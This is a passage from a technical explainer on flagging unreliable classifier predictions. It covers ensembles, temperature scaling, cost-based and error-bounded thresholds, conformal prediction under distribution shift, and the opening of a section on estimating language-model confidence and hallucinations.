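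Applying BatchEnsemble to fewer layers is unlikely to save much, because Blørstad's group found that performance on an artificial task dropped significantly when fewer than the last eight layers of a ten-layer network used it. A builder trying the method should first measure how much the members disagree on shifted validation images. If the disagreement stays close to zero, as it did on CIFAR-10, the extra members add almost nothing.

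### How many members to train

The link between disagreement and the Brier score gives a simple rule. If the members differ only in their random seeds, an ensemble of $M$ networks achieves on average a share

$$1 - \frac{1}{M}$$

of the improvement that an infinitely large ensemble would give over a single network. Two members give half of it, five give 80%, ten give 90% and twenty give 95%.

Experiments fit this pattern fairly well. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), a study of industrial images, reports that Lakshminarayanan's group found a clear improvement with five members and little further improvement beyond ten. In the El Niño study, performance levelled off at about 10 to 20 members. Kim and colleagues found that their language models' remaining excess loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/M$.

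Five networks are therefore a reasonable start. The builder can train five and count the accepted errors at the intended coverage for ensembles of one to five, averaging over the possible combinations at each size. Suppose the count is 50 for one network and 40 for five. If it follows the same curve, it would be about 39 for ten, which hardly justifies doubling the computation. This is only a guide, because the count may not follow the curve exactly.

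Any threshold on disagreement has to be set again when the number of members $M$ changes, because measured disagreement grows with $M$, by about an eighth on average when an ensemble goes from five members to ten. The best training settings can change too. Kim's group found that large ensembles did best when each member trained for longer and with less regularisation than would suit a single model. Each member then overfits, but the members do so in different ways, so averaging cancels much of the resulting error.

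## Calibrating the confidence

A confidence score can rank predictions well and still have misleading values. For example, a network might be right on only 90% of the images it classifies with a confidence of 0.98. Calibration methods use labelled validation data to correct such values after training.

### When the ranking is enough

Only the ranking of the confidences matters when a builder flags the least confident fifth of predictions or chooses the threshold that gives a 1% selective risk on validation data. Squaring every confidence would change that threshold, but not which predictions the system flags.

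Calibration matters when the number itself enters a decision. Suppose a clerk's check costs 20 cents and a misdirected letter costs two dollars. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p) \times 2$ dollars on average, so the system should accept only when $p$ is above 0.90. With a checking cost $c$ and an error cost $L$, the rule is

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

For a registered letter whose loss would cost 20 dollars, the confidence cutoff for accepting an answer without a check rises to 0.99. When an error costs 2 dollars, the cutoff is 0.90. If answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right only 80% of the time, accepting one saves a 20-cent check but loses an average of 40 cents to errors.

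People who read a model's confidence also need it to be accurate. A doctor, for example, may weigh a diagnosis given with 90% confidence against the risk of another test. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, add that some tasks do not allow a model to abstain and may require well-calibrated probabilities instead.

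### Temperature scaling

The usual method is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It works as follows:

1. Keep the trained network fixed and record its logits for a set of labelled validation images.
2. Divide every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax.
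3. Choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss, where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $i$:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

4. Use that $T$ for every new input.

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the predicted class. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.867 at $T=1$ and 0.665 at $T=2$.

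For example, suppose a two-class network gives every image a confidence of 0.98 and is right on 90% of them. A confidence of 0.98 corresponds to a gap of 3.89 between the two logits, and 0.90 to a gap of 2.20. The log loss is lowest at $T = 3.89/2.20 \approx 1.77$, which turns every 0.98 into 0.90.

The temperature $T$ is a single number, which is hard to overfit and easy to find. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$ and has a single minimum if the network makes at least one error on the validation set. With no errors, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, so the method pushes every confidence towards 100%. A network with 98% accuracy has a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 images. Requiring $T$ to be at least 1 prevents the method from raising confidence, but also leaves an underconfident network uncorrected.

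The temperature with the lowest log loss doesn't always have the lowest ECE. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling made ECE worse for some models. As an alternative, Mattei and Loureiro describe picking the $T$ at which average confidence equals accuracy.

The validation labels can also hide ambiguity. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compared temperatures fitted to one label per example with temperatures fitted to the range of labels that different people gave. On small photographs, fitting to the range of labels gave temperatures about 1.3 times as high, but the Brier scores differed by at most about 3%. The difference in Brier score reached 17% for one model that judged how two sentences relate, a task on which people disagree more.

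### Other calibrators

For two classes, Platt scaling multiplies the logit gap by one fitted number and adds another, the offset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case where the offset is zero. The offset can correct a network that leans towards one class. It can also change some answers and reorder the confidences, because it raises confidence in predictions of one class and lowers it for the other.

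Matrix scaling, the version for many classes, replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. With 1,000 classes, it fits just over a million numbers, while vector scaling fits only one factor and one offset per class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear type that never changes the predicted class. Rabanser and Papernot advise against vector scaling for flagging unreliable predictions, citing results by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which it consistently lowered AUROC.

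Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. It sorts the validation predictions by confidence and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they break that rule. Applied to the ten predictions worked through by hand earlier, it gives the least confident one a value of 0, the next six 0.83 and the top three 1. Values of exactly 0 and 1 from only ten examples show how easily it overfits. It also creates ties, such as the six predictions at 0.83, so a builder who uses the new values to flag predictions should break ties with the original score.

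Some calibrators give each input its own temperature. Density-aware calibration bases this temperature partly on how far the image's features lie from those of its nearest neighbours. Such methods can change how predictions rank by confidence, even with two classes. Cattelan and Silva note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that logit normalisation, the repair for networks trained with label smoothing, also amounts to a temperature that varies with the input.

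### Whether temperature scaling changes the ranking

A common claim is that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* uses this phrase for the order of the classes within one input, which indeed cannot change. Flags depend on the order of different inputs by confidence, and that order is safe only when there are two classes. In that case, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* shows, a confidence $s$ becomes

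$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/T}}$$

A higher $s$ always gives a higher $s_T$. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, a single temperature reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and left the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

With three classes, two inputs can change places:

| Input | Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
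| A | 1, 0, −12 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| B | 1.8, 0, 0 | 0.752 | 0.552 |

Input A has one class that scores close to its top class, and input B has two. A higher temperature narrows the gaps between class scores, so both of B's close classes gain probability, while A's third class scores too low to have much effect. The order of the two inputs by confidence switches at a temperature of about 1.15 and stays switched at every higher one.

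The confidence at temperature $T$ depends on the gaps between the top logit and the others:

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \ne \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}}-z_j)/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the runner-up class dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches a ranking by logit margin. As $T$ grows large, it approaches a ranking by the top logit minus the average logit, which weights every class equally, even implausible ones.

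Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps must be rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But a swap only requires the fitted temperature to pass one of those temperatures, not to equal it, so the argument doesn't show how often swaps happen.

### How much the reordering matters

Experimental results are mixed on whether temperature scaling improves AUROC. Galil and colleagues tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and concluded that it "consistently and greatly" does. But in their results, models with a fitted temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Cattelan and Silva describe the same study as finding gains for some models and losses for others.

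The formula's two limits may explain this pattern. A temperature below 1 brings the ranking closer to a ranking by margin, while a temperature above 1 gives more weight to hundreds of implausible classes. If so, raising the temperature, the usual correction for overconfidence, is more likely to make the flags worse than lowering it.

Rabanser and Papernot found much smaller effects. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling hardly changed the gap between their networks' ranking and a perfect one, while a deep ensemble reduced it most. Results on CIFAR-10 and the car models were similar. Self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain examples during training, reduced the gap slightly. Rabanser and Papernot credit "feature-aware calibrators" with the improvement, but neither an ensemble nor self-adaptive training is a calibrator that a builder can fit to an existing network.

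In a further experiment, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from its 512 features. On CIFAR-100 and the car models, the small network's advantage over the ResNet's own confidence grew during training, even after temperature scaling, but it hardly grew with an ensemble.

This suggests that the features contain information about errors that the MSP lacks. However, the experiment measured squared error, which also reflects calibration, and did not test the predictor as a score for flagging predictions. CANARY, which uses features to rank predictions, improved only slightly on the MSP.

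A builder who wants better flags can choose $T$ to minimise the area under the risk-coverage curve instead of the log loss, as Cattelan and Silva do. The resulting scores may be badly calibrated, but isotonic regression can correct them afterwards, with ties broken as before. If no temperature helps, the score needs a larger change. In Cattelan and Silva's example, an EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach a 2% selective risk at any coverage with MSP, but reached it at 55.3% coverage with a different score.

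### After a distribution shift

A calibrator learns from old data how often predictions at each level of confidence were right. Suppose the post office changes its scanner, and the two-class network above still gives every image a confidence of 0.98 but is now right on only 70% of them. The calibrated confidence remains 0.90, although the correct temperature would now be about 4.6 instead of 1.77. The builder needs labelled images from the new scanner to detect this, because the network's confidence hasn't changed.

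Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues made this weakness widely known in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They found that temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data and under small shifts, but deep ensembles did much better as the shift grew.

Temperatures fitted on clear images can fail on degraded ones, even with large pretrained models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such models on satellite images with simulated cloud. Temperature scaling improved calibration on clear images, but at the third level of cloud severity it slightly raised the average ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. Ensembles helped only partly. The study trained only a final classifier on top of each model, so fine-tuning the whole network might give different results.

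Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, fine-tuned whole networks. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners and photographs from new locations. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of the calibrator.

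The best correction for a single network was to add unrelated images to the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary validation images. This improved calibration under shift even for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like the textures. Once every calibrator had these images, plain temperature scaling and more complex methods did not differ significantly. Density-aware calibration helped considerably on mammograms, hurt in some tests on tissue slides and made little difference on several other datasets.

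The textures probably work by lowering confidence in general, which helps when a shift has made the network overconfident. But they often worsen calibration on ordinary images, so a builder who expects few shifts may reasonably decide not to use them.

The advice for ensembles is different. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three models at a time and found that calibrating each member before averaging worked best under shift, while calibrating the average was often better on ordinary data. Averaging calibrated members lowers their confidence further, which probably explains both results. Adding textures as well often made the ensembles worse.

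Roschewitz and colleagues found that, without any later calibration, networks trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on overly certain predictions were the best calibrated under shift. They measured ECE and the Brier score, but not how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. Label smoothing made that ranking worse in experiments by Xia and colleagues, so these networks could give more accurate probabilities but be worse at flagging errors.

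If the builder can guess what will change, they can also fit the calibrator on augmented validation images, as Tomani and colleagues proposed in 2021. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this works only as far as the augmentations resemble the real shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adjusts a pretrained model's temperature on unlabelled new images until its predictions match the confidence of a second model. The second model is usually somewhat overconfident under shift too, and the method can pass that overconfidence on to the first.

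### Rare classes and subgroups

Good calibration overall can hide opposite errors in different groups. Suppose a zip-code reader gives each of 10,000 digits a confidence of 0.90:

| Digits | Number | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 8,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Handwritten | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The overall ECE is zero. But if each error costs two dollars, accepting a printed digit costs 10 cents on average and accepting a handwritten one costs 60 cents, three times the price of a clerk's check.

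Calibrating the groups separately changes the confidences to 0.95 and 0.70. Printed digits now rank above handwritten ones, which improves the flags and raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.72. A single temperature could not do this if the two groups had the same logits.

A single temperature also cannot correct a network that is overconfident about rare classes and underconfident about common ones. To check for this, the builder should group validation images by predicted class, because the true class is unknown once the network is in use.

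Multicalibration extends the requirement to many groups at once, including overlapping groups and groups defined by the network's features. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues (2025), which links failures of multicalibration to how much better another model can predict the network's errors than the network's own confidence can. A small network trained to predict errors, like the one described above, can therefore help find miscalibrated groups that nobody had specified.

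The standard measure of multicalibration error in effect multiplies each group's error by its share of the data. For the handwritten digits, this gives 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04. Even a large error on a rare condition therefore counts for little. If 40 of 10,000 images were foggy and a classifier got 60% of them right with an average confidence of 0.98, its error of 38 percentage points on those images would count as only 0.0015. The builder should therefore report confidence and accuracy separately for each group that matters.

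Small groups are also hard to calibrate. Accuracy measured on 2,000 handwritten digits is uncertain by about 2 percentage points in either direction, but accuracy measured on 40 foggy images is uncertain by about 15. A calibrator fitted to those 40 images would partly fit noise. Until more foggy images are labeled, it may be safer to send every one to a person.

Correcting the groups also changes who waits for a human check. With a threshold of 0.90, the corrected zip-code reader sends every handwritten digit to the clerk and none of the printed ones. When the groups are patients or loan applicants, such differences can be unfair. Rabanser and Papernot warn that selective classifiers may abstain far more often for some groups and widen existing disparities. The builder should therefore also report coverage for each group.

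## Setting the threshold and bounding the error rate

The builder can set the threshold for flagging answers based on how much harm an error would do, how many cases people can review, or the maximum error rate allowed among accepted answers.

### A threshold from costs

The post office's rule, which accepts an answer when $p > 1 - c/L$ and otherwise sends the letter to a clerk, is called Chow's rule after C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s. If an error costs $L = 50$ and a review costs $c = 1$, the system should accept only answers with a calibrated confidence above $1 - 1/50$, or 98%. No other threshold has a lower expected cost, because the rule selects the option with the lower expected cost for every input.

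This assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they get 1% of cases wrong, the expected cost of a review is $1 + 0.01 \times 50 = 1.5$, and the threshold falls to 97%. The cost of a review can also differ between inputs, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a more general rule that allows for this.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which are never available in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) replies in effect that the system only needs to determine which side of the threshold each probability is on. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8, and the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold, where large errors can lead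 to wrong decisions. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues that proposed separate thresholds for different classes as a remedy.

The harm an error causes often can't be quantified. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a car's autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where any figure for the harm of doing so would be close to a guess.

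### A threshold from review capacity

If the clerks can check 500 of the 10,000 letters that arrive each day, the system can flag the 5% with the lowest confidence. The builder can set the threshold from the confidence scores of recent letters, without labels. The daily number of flags would vary by about 20 either way by chance, and a change in the mail could shift it much more. If letters can wait until the end of the day, the system can sort them by confidence and send exactly the lowest 500 to the clerks.

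This limits the workload but not the error rate. Pietraszek's bounded-abstention model is a compromise that minimises the loss from errors while keeping the share of flagged cases below a set limit.

### When errors are rare

Most flagged cases can be false alarms even when the score is good. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and a flag catches 80% of the errors but also marks 10% of the correct answers. The flag catches 160 errors and marks 980 correct answers, so reviewers receive 1,140 cases, of which only 14% are errors. The other 40 errors remain among the 8,860 accepted cases. The table shows the same flag applied to classifiers that make more or fewer errors.

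| Errors in 10,000 cases | Cases flagged | Share of flags that are errors | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,400 | 67% | 400 | 5.3% |
| 200 | 1,140 | 14% | 40 | 0.45% |
| 20 | 1,014 | 1.6% | 4 | 0.04% |

A flag can be worth using even if few of the predictions it flags are real errors. With 200 errors, a cost of 50 per error and a cost of 1 per review, the total cost falls from 10,000 to 3,140 if the reviewers correct every error they see. With only 20 errors, it rises from 1,000 to 1,214, so the flag costs more than it saves and the threshold should be lower.

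### A threshold from a target error rate

Suppose the accepted answers must have an error rate of at most 1%. The builder finds a threshold at which 20 of 2,000 accepted validation cases are wrong, which is exactly 1.0%. The true error rate could easily be higher, because another 2,000 cases might have contained 28 errors. The exact upper bound $b$ for $k$ errors among $m$ accepted cases solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

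where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. For 20 errors in 2,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is about 1.45%. If the true rate were that high, only one sample in twenty would contain 20 errors or fewer.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, the builder needs a stricter threshold, at which no more than 12 of 2,000 accepted cases are wrong. If none are wrong, 299 accepted cases are enough.

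### Trying many thresholds

The bound holds for a threshold that the builder fixed before looking at the labels. If the builder tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, its good result is probably partly luck. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of passing a bad threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one bad threshold passes. Thresholds close together accept mostly the same cases, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

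Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With $m$ validation cases, this takes $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps, or 13 for 5,000 images. They divide $\delta$ by the number of steps, so in their CIFAR-10 experiment, where $\delta$ was 0.001, each step's share of $\delta$ was about 0.00008.

However, their published bound for that experiment seems too low. The model was wrong on about 31 of the 3,911 accepted validation images. They report an upper bound of 0.99%, but the formula above gives about 1.5% for the same counts and allowance. The error rate on their check images was 0.92%, which is below both figures and so can't show which is right. Their proof also treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses the labels to decide which threshold to try next.

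Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the second problem by listing all the candidate thresholds beforehand. For each one, they compute a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true selective risk were exactly at the limit $\alpha$. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. The simplest correction for testing many thresholds, Bonferroni's, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 1,001 thresholds and $\delta = 0.1$, each p-value must be below about 0.0001, so the correction rejects many safe thresholds.

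Fixed-sequence testing does not need to divide $\delta$ among the thresholds. The builder starts at the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full $\delta$, moves to the next if it passes, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. The order has to be fixed before anyone sees the validation labels.

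A very strict threshold may accept too few cases to pass the test even if it is safe, and the sequence would then end immediately. In an ImageNet experiment with 5,000 validation images, a 15% limit on selective risk and $\delta = 0.1$, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. A threshold that accepts exactly 25 images passes with one error but not with two. For a 1% limit and $\delta = 0.05$, the sequence should start at a threshold that accepts at least 299 cases, and preferably many more.

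### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, gives a different kind of guarantee. The system returns a set of classes for each input, and the set contains the right class at least, say, 90% of the time. The common "split" version works as follows with 999 validation images and an error level $\alpha$ of 10%:

1. For each validation image, compute a score that is higher when the true class looks less plausible. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.
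2. Sort the 999 scores and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = 900$, counting from the smallest. Call it $q$.
3. For a new image, compute the score of every class and return all the classes with a score of $q$ or less.

If $q$ is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A clear 3 gets the set {3}. A hooked downstroke with a probability of 0.55 for "1" and 0.40 for "7" gets {1, 7}. The set is empty if no class reaches 0.15.

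Suppose the 999 validation images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the thousand is equally likely. The score of the new image's true class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. If its rank is 900 or lower, at most 899 validation scores are below it, so it is no greater than $q$ and the set contains the true class. This happens with probability 900/1,000, or 90%, and ties can only raise it. The result holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce large sets.

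In the literature, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the truth. The term "set coverage" distinguishes it from a selective classifier's coverage.

The 90% is an average over possible validation sets and new images. For a particular validation set of 999 images, the true set coverage will usually be between about 88% and 92%. A builder who wants at least 90% with 95% confidence can set the threshold at roughly the 915th smallest score. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this stronger guarantee requires independent scores from the same distribution.

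Set coverage is also an average over cases and, like overall calibration, can hide differences between groups. With the earlier mix of 80% printed and 20% handwritten digits, a set coverage of 90% could mean 95% for the printed digits and 70% for the handwritten ones. The builder can restore 90% in each group by repeating the procedure on each group's validation images. With only 40 foggy images, the threshold would be the 37th smallest score, and the true set coverage in fog could easily be 5 percentage points above or below 90%. No procedure can guarantee useful sets for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

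### Prediction sets and accepted answers

A natural way to flag answers with these sets is to accept an answer when its set contains one class and flag it otherwise. The 90% coverage guarantee does not apply to the accepted answers alone. Suppose that, of 1,000 sets, 600 contain a single class and 100 omit the true class. If all 100 are single-class sets, the error rate of the accepted answers is 17%. In general, the selective risk can be as high as $\alpha$ divided by the share of single-class sets. To cap it at 1% in this example, the builder would have to set $\alpha$ to at most 0.6%, which would enlarge the sets and leave fewer with a single class.

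Fixed-sequence testing bounds the error rate among accepted answers, so it is the more direct method when the aim is to keep that rate low. Prediction sets are more useful when a person will look at the remaining candidates. For example, a clerk can choose between 1 and 7 faster than among all ten digits.

*Learn then Test* can also combine an OOD flag with prediction sets. On CIFAR-10, Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned one threshold for flagging OOD images and another for the sets. They required, with 90% confidence, that the system flag at most 5% of ordinary images as OOD and that the sets for the rest contain the correct label 99% of the time. The system flagged more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs. This detection rate is an experimental result, with no guarantee that it would hold for other kinds of OOD images.

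### Conformal risk control

A missing class is not always the right measure of error. When a system outlines a polyp in an image of the gut, for example, the share of the polyp that it misses matters more. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss with an upper limit $B$, as long as a more cautious setting $\lambda$ never increases it. They choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

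$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ validation cases. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, to allow for the new case whose loss nobody knows yet. With a loss of 1 for a set that misses the truth and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

In the polyp experiment, $n$ was 1,000 and $\alpha$ was 10%, so the average loss on the validation images could be at most 9.91%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of missed polyp pixels was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average met the target, as it should, but given the spread, the loss on the test images was above 10% in perhaps 45% of the splits. A hospital that calibrates one system once may want a bound that holds for that system with high confidence.

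Selective risk does not meet the condition on the loss, because a stricter threshold can raise the risk. In the earlier example of ten predictions, the risk rose from 20% with no predictions flagged to 25% at a threshold of 0.96. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the standard method can fail by almost any amount for losses like this.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a version for selective classification. It takes the lowest threshold at which the error rate among accepted validation answers is at most $\alpha$, and adds a correction for how unstable that choice is:

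$$\text{selective risk} \le \alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

Here $K$ is the largest number of ranks by which the threshold moves when one case is removed from the data. The builder can estimate the average of $K$ by repeating the calculation on random resamples. If $n$ is 999, $\alpha$ is 5% and $K$ averages 5, the bound is 5.95%. A score that ranks errors well tends to give a small $K$, because the error rate then moves quickly past $\alpha$.

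The formula appears to omit dividing the correction by the coverage. The proof bounds a loss averaged over all inputs, and the division is needed to turn this into a bound on the error rate among accepted answers. With this division, the bound in the example would be 6.9% at 50% coverage. Like the other conformal guarantees, the bound also holds on average over validation sets, whereas the bound in *Learn then Test* holds for the chosen threshold with probability $1-\delta$.

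### Smaller sets from test-time augmentation

Conformal sets are often too large to be useful. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that an ImageNet classifier with 76% accuracy needed an average of 38 classes per set to reach 99% set coverage. They reduced the average set size by applying test-time augmentation to the network's logits before computing the scores. They used 20% of the validation images to learn how much weight to give each alteration and the other 80% to set the conformal threshold. Using the same images for both steps could have broken exchangeability, because the weights would fit those images better than new ones.

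The table shows the average set size with twelve kinds of alteration, using a conformal score called RAPS that penalises large sets.

| Dataset (classes) | 95% target, original | 95% target, augmented | 99% target, original | 99% target, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000) | 5.64 | 4.89 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| iNaturalist (10,000) | 7.99 | 6.68 | 61.4 | 53.2 |
| CUB-Birds (200) | 3.62 | 3.57 | 15.3 | 14.0 |

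On ImageNet at the 95% target, the measured set coverage was 95.1% without augmentation and 95.2% with it. The gains on the birds dataset were small, possibly because it had only about 2,800 validation images.

The smaller sets provide little information about flags, because augmentation corrected the top answer in only 3% of the sets that shrank. Mostly it moved the true class up from far down the list, for example from 200th place to 100th, so the set could include it with fewer wrong classes.

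A second conformal score, APS, missed its 95% coverage target even on ordinary ImageNet images, with set coverage of 93.1% without augmentation and 94.3% with it. Chance cannot explain a gap that large with this many validation images, so the implementation probably departed from the standard procedure. The RAPS results do not have this problem.

### When the data shifts

Shanmugam and colleagues also tested four kinds of image corruption, with the weights and thresholds still set on clean images. Augmentation made the sets 14% smaller on average without lowering set coverage. But coverage was below its target with and without augmentation, so augmentation did not restore the guarantee.

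Corruption breaks exchangeability. If a new scanner makes digits paler and the true class tends to get a lower probability, a new digit's score is more likely to rank near the top of the thousand than anywhere else. A change in the mix of inputs can also break exchangeability. If handwritten digits go from 20% to 50% of the mail, sets that cover 95% of printed digits and 70% of handwritten ones drop from 90% to 82.5% coverage overall. The binomial bounds on selective risk also depend on new cases coming from the same distribution, so these changes invalidate them too.

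**Weighting.** Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for a known change in the inputs. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, the method weights each validation score by how much more common such an input is in the new data:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the mail example, printed digits get a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and handwritten ones get $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The weighted threshold restores 90% over the new mix, though not within each group. This works only if the right answer for a given input has not changed. The builder usually has to estimate the weights, for instance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

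Weighting can't supply information that the old data lacks. If the 999 validation images each have a weight of 1 and a new image has a weight above 111, the method returns every class, which amounts to abstaining. Abstaining is sensible for a scan paler than almost all the validation images, but if most new scans are that pale, the builder needs new labels.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that set coverage falls by at most $\rho$ if the old and new distributions are within $\rho$ of each other in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The bound can be very loose. In the mail example, $\rho$ is 0.3, so the guaranteed coverage is only 60%, while the actual coverage is 82.5%. If every scan from the new machine is recognisably paler than the old ones, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless,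 even if the classifier reads the new scans accurately.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates on unlabelled new images by treating the classifier's predictions as labels. The classifier always gives its predicted class the highest score, so this alone would tend to set the threshold too low. To correct for this, the method replaces some predictions with random labels, depending on how uncertain the classifier is. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it reduced the loss of set coverage but produced larger sets. Its theoretical guarantee weakens as the shift grows and as the classifier gets worse.

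**Adapting over time.** Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the error level after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the long-run share of misses approaches 10% however the data changes. After a sudden shift, the sets can still miss far more often for a while, and later be too large, which brings the average back down.

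The method also needs the true label of each case soon after the prediction. In a system that abstains, reviewers mainly label the flagged cases, which are not typical of the accepted ones. To use adaptive updates, or to recalculate any of the bounds on accepted answers, the post office would have to send a random sample of its accepted letters to the clerks as well.

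## Estimating confidence in a language model's answers

An image classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of classes, but a language model builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can word the same answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "The capital is Paris" a probability of 0.4. Its most likely wording then has a probability of only 0.5, although the model gives the right city a total probability of at least 0.9. A long answer can also mix right and wrong claims. If it contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

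A hallucination is a false but plausible statement from a language model. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so asking again may produce a different one. Confabulations are much easier to detect than errors that a model repeats every time.

### Token probabilities and stated percentages

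The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

Multiplying the token probabilities penalises longer answers. Five tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. Averaging the log probabilities removes most of the effect of length, but the score still falls when the model could have phrased the same answer differently. Many commercial models also don't provide access to their token probabilities. A developer can run the answer through an open model instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, not the first model's.

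A simpler option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, but the percentage is generated text, and ordinary training doesn't tie it to accuracy. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very difficult questions, collects these percentages and measures how much they differ from the model's accuracy. This tests calibration, so a good result doesn't show that the percentages help flag errors.

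A related method, p(True), prompts the model with several of its own sampled answers and a question about whether the leading one is true or false. The score is the probability of the token "True". Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, gave the model up to 20 labelled examples for this task.

### Semantic entropy

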